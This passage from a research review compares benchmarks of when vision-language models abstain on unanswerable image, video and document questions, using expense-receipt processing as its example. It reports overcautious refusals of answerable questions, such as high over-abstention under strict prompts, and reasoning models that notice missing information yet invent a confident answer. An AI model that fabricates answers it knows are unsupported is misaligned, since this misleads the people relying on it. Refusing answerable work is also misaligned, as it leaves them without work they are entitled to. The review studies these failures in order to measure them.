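The second prompt still told the model to "just write the option number", and 5 was the only number it mentioned, so a model that followed the format had little else to write. LLaVA also abstained on 97.2% of 1,000 answerable questions, so its high scores don't show that it can recognize unanswerable ones. The prompt's wording may explain part of the other models' gains too, so those gains are not clear evidence that a list of answers makes models guess more.

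Tripathi's benchmark VB (March 2026) is more useful for measuring over-abstention. It has 100 groups of questions about what is visible in a photograph, such as whether the text on a sign is readable. For each group, Tripathi changed one detail of the scene and took the photograph again, and reworded the question so that the right answer flipped. Models can choose ABSTAIN, but each of the 300 items in the main score has a definite answer, so every abstention on them is an over-abstention, although it still earns a quarter of a point.

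GPT-5 abstained on 78 of the 300 items, GPT-4o on 16 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 14. GPT-5 was right on 85.1% of the questions it answered and GPT-4o on 83.1%, so GPT-5 gave about 15 fewer wrong answers but also about 47 fewer right ones. The extra abstentions are worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

Six of the nine models also did better when the question changed than when the picture changed. When Gemini 3.1 Pro got the original item right, it was right on 87% of the reworded questions but only 66% of the new photographs. A model may therefore adjust its answer when the developer rewrites the prompt, yet miss the difference between a complete receipt and a torn one.

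### Hidden objects and misleading viewpoints

Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight VLMs on SpatialUncertain, a benchmark of computer-generated rooms. They placed furniture in front of an object, then asked about the object's position, depth or size. "Cannot determine" was always one of the options.

| Model | Right on answerable questions | Abstained when the object was hidden |
|---|---|---|
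| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.9% | 8.3% |
| Random guessing | 32.3% | 23.3% |

Three models, including GPT-5.4, abstained less often than random guessing would. Newer models weren't always better, since GPT-4o abstained three times as often as GPT-5.4 when the object was hidden. Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off between answering and abstaining, which GPT-4o's results fit. But Gemini 3.0 Flash came second on both measures, so some models are better than others at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

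The models did well when asked directly whether the object was visible, but they often failed to use that information when asked about something else, such as the object's size. Prompting GPT-5-mini to check visibility before answering raised its abstention rate on hidden objects from 8.4% to 30.4%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2% to 54.7%.

Misleading viewpoints were even harder. On 627 questions about computer-generated images that suggested the wrong size relation, GPT-5.4 gave that wrong answer 61.1% of the time and abstained 16.7%. The problem also occurred with real photographs, where GPT-5-mini gave contradictory answers from different viewpoints for 30 of 35 pairs of objects.

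Given five views, GPT-5.4 chose the informative one 70.9% of the time, against 20% for guessing. It succeeded only 28.5% of the time in a second task, where it had to either answer correctly from the misleading view or abstain and then choose a better one. The expenses program could therefore use the model to identify what new photograph is needed, but shouldn't rely on it to detect that one is needed.

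### Video

In August 2026, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, reported results for 16 VLMs on 1,404 pairs of questions about simulated physics, such as which way a seesaw tips. In each pair, one question has an answer that the video shows. The other is unanswerable because a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question itself makes no sense. The main score is

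accuracy on answerable questions × max(0, abstention recall − over-abstention rate).

Always abstaining and never abstaining both score zero.

The plain prompt didn't mention abstaining. The guided prompt added one sentence telling the model not to guess and to respond "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. The table shows results for six of the models, with the plain prompt first in each column.

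| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% → 72% | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% → 65% | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 70% → 71% | 38% → 66% | 1.4% → 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% → 71% | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% → 66% | 3% → 34% | 0.1% → 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47% → 46% | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% |

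A plain sentence can therefore be enough, without the threats in Madhusudhan and colleagues' prompt. The plain sentence barely reduced most models' accuracy, probably because the answerable videos show the outcome clearly. A receipt with a smudged but legible total would be a harder test of over-abstention.

A third prompt asked for JSON with a reason and a final answer. Abstention recall stayed within 7 points of the plain-prompt result for every model except the small LLaVA-Video-7B, which fell from 35% to 15%, out of 16 models tested. The answer field accepted any text, so a model could still write that it couldn't tell, which the required enums in PhantomFill didn't allow.

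Models were better at rejecting impossible questions than at noticing missing footage. In an initial evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 54.6% of impossible questions about chaotic scenes, such as tumbling dice, but on only 6.5% of questions where the video of such a scene stopped too early. The second figure was 16.9% in the main results, so the gap may be smaller. Some of the impossible questions, such as one about the weight of a color, can be rejected without watching the video, so success on them is weak evidence that a model will notice when part of an image is missing, as with a torn receipt.

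Pramono and colleagues argue that models detect missing evidence but don't express it. Classifiers trained on Qwen3-VL-8B's activations for one kind of unanswerable question could identify another kind with an AUROC of up to 0.91, though choosing the best layer using the test labels somewhat inflates that figure. For more direct evidence, they pushed the activations toward the pattern for missing evidence. This raised abstention on answerable videos from 11% to 54% with the guided prompt, but only from 0% to 1% with the plain one. In this model, the prompt seems to determine whether the internal signal can affect the answer. The effect was weaker in Gemma and absent in LLaVA.

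### Documents and retrieved evidence

*Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents* (Napolitano, Cagliero and Battiloro, March 2026) builds its benchmark, VRD-UQA, from answerable questions about multi-page documents in two older datasets. It replaces details in the questions with others from the same document, for example changing 2009 to 2011 in a question about road deaths. Gemini 2.5 Flash and human reviewers checked the results, leaving 593 unanswerable questions.

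The 12 models received one to three pages of a document at a time, and a document counted as correct only if the model replied "No answer" every time. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored highest, with 59.9% on one dataset and 58.1% on the other. OpenAI's o3 scored 23.9% and 16.3%, and Phi-4 Multimodal scored 7.0% and 3.7%.

Errors add up over a long document. On the first dataset, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 83.5% of individual checks right but only 46.0% of whole documents. If checks were independent, four at that rate would all succeed 49% of the time. An office that photographs a long receipt in several parts would face the same problem, since the model could invent a date from any of the photographs.

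The hardest questions were those in which a detail had been replaced with another from the same page. Asking for the return-by date on a torn receipt poses a similar problem. Models did better when they were told that a question might be unanswerable or given the page's OCR text, and best with both.

Models that answer from search results have to decide whether those results contain the answer. In *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (April 2026), Moratelli, Davis and colleagues tested 20 VLMs on VLM-DeflectionBench, a set of 2,775 questions that require outside knowledge. The table compares five of the models when given only the right evidence and when given only irrelevant or misleading evidence.

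| Model | Right evidence: correct | Right evidence: abstained | Misleading evidence: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.1% | 14.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 26.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.1% | 41.7% | 88.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 42.6% | 47.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.0% | 5.1% | 13.7% |

Models that abstained more when the evidence was misleading generally also abstained more when it was correct. Claude Opus 4 gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions with misleading evidence, but it declined to answer more than 40% of the questions it had the evidence to answer.

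Stricter instructions reduced accuracy much more for some models than for others. When given only misleading evidence, Mistral abstained 98.2% of the time under the strictest prompt, up from 57.6%. But when correct and misleading evidence appeared together, the same prompt cut its accuracy from 57.7% to 9.2%. For Ovis2-16B, abstention on misleading evidence rose from 5.7% to 62.3%, while accuracy on mixed evidence fell only from 57.9% to 50.9%.

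Text could also stop models from using an image. When the correct evidence was an image and the misleading evidence was text, Mistral and Keye-1.5-8B answered about 1% of the questions correctly and abstained on more than 80%. Moratelli and colleagues conclude that misleading text overrides correct visual evidence, but the high abstention rates suggest that the models found no answer in the text and did not use the image. A developer who sends an employee's notes along with the receipt should check that the model still uses the photograph.

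### Reasoning training and model size

Some of the evidence that reasoning makes abstention worse comes from text-only tests. In September 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues published results for 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They compared two open-weight models with versions that had extra training in reasoning. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even on math and science questions, which such training targets. Some wrote in their reasoning that information was missing, then made it up and gave a definite answer. Letting the models reason longer produced more right answers but generally less abstention.

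A careful system prompt raised abstention, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes models' underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. Their evidence that reasoning training harms abstention comes mainly from two pairs of old models.

To study what happens during reasoning, Liu, Liu and colleagues gave five open-weight reasoning models 1,000 text-only math problems with missing or faulty information (*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, presented in January 2026). The models abstained on 18% to 52% of the problems. Otherwise, they either made up an answer or kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens. In an application, running out of tokens would look like a broken response rather than an abstention.

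The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an answer. On problems where the model had originally run out of tokens, it answered "I don't know" at least once in 53% to 85% of cases, compared with 19% to 47% where it had made up an answer. A classifier using the models' activations also distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems, mostly with more than 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

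This is good evidence that the models often detect the flaw in a problem without acting on it. Another test, in which the models correctly explained the flaw in more than 80% of cases, is less convincing because the prompt told them the problem was unanswerable and asked why. A method that monitors the reasoning and intervenes raised the abstention rate of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B from 37.0% to 74.3%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 70.4% to 68.0%.

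On images, the effect of reasoning varies by model. The table shows abstention recall from TRAPSBench.

| Model | Plain prompt: no reasoning → reasoning | Guided prompt: no reasoning → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% → 49% | 63% → 78% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 38% → 29% | 66% → 74% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 12% → 10% | 66% → 57% |

Reasoning helped Gemini with both prompts and hurt GPT-5 with both, though GPT-5 got only slightly worse with the plain prompt. It hurt Qwen3-VL with the plain prompt and helped with the guided one. However, the two Qwen versions had different training, while the Gemini and GPT-5 rows compare settings of the same model. Still, these results give no reason to expect a 24% drop on images. A developer should test the torn receipts using the final prompt, with reasoning on and off.

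A model's size seems to affect abstention less than its family does. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference in abstention between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues found that larger models abstained more, but their largest had only 14 billion parameters. On images, MoHoBench found a modest correlation of 0.46 between size and abstention. The larger Qwen2.5-VL model scored 14 and 9 points higher than the smaller one on the two datasets in VRD-UQA, whereas the larger InternVL3 model scored higher on one and lower on the other.

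### Problems with the tests

How a benchmark selects its questions can raise or lower every score. MoHoBench kept questions that strong models had tried to answer, which makes it harder, while VRD-UQA kept questions that Gemini had recognized as unanswerable, which probably makes it easier. The papers on these two benchmarks and on VB report no human scores on the same tests, so it is hard to say how far the models fall short of what is possible.

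Some of the labels are debatable. About a third of the questions in MoHoBench ask for opinions or philosophical judgments, such as whether a photograph of elephants suggests that all living things are connected. A model can offer a view on these without inventing visual evidence. *VisionTrap* includes the question of how Zeus generates electricity, which a model could reasonably answer from mythology. In VRD-UQA, some questions say "table" where the original said "figure". A helpful assistant might point out the mistake and answer anyway, which the benchmark would count as an error.

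If software erases the date from a receipt, it may leave a smooth patch that a model can learn to treat as a sign of a missing date, and the model may then do worse on a real tear. Pramono and colleagues avoid this by simulating each scene, but their videos look nothing like an office photograph. Tripathi's method of taking the picture again suits receipts better. The office can photograph a receipt whole, tear off the top and photograph it again. If it has to use software, it should also erase something irrelevant from the receipts that keep their date, so that an edit doesn't always mean a missing date.

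An option such as "cannot determine" also hints that some questions have no answer. This hint sometimes has little effect. In SpatialUncertain, GPT-5-mini rarely chose the option, and results on 600 open-ended questions were close to those with options. In TRAPSBench, however, one sentence of instruction more than doubled recall for several models. Scores without a hint show whether a model abstains unprompted, but the expenses program always offers an escape value, so scores with the hint are a better guide for it.

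These tests differ most from office work in their share of unanswerable questions, which is 50% in TRAPSBench and 100% in MoHoBench and VRD-UQA. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 receipts have a torn-off date and that Gemini 3.1 Pro abstains at the same rates as it did on the videos. It would abstain on 6 torn receipts and about 15 readable ones with the plain prompt, and on about 17 torn receipts and 41 readable ones with the guided prompt. The guided prompt's extra sentence would therefore prevent about 11 invented dates and send about 26 more readable receipts to the clerk. That is worthwhile if an invented date is worse for the office than two or three unnecessary checks.
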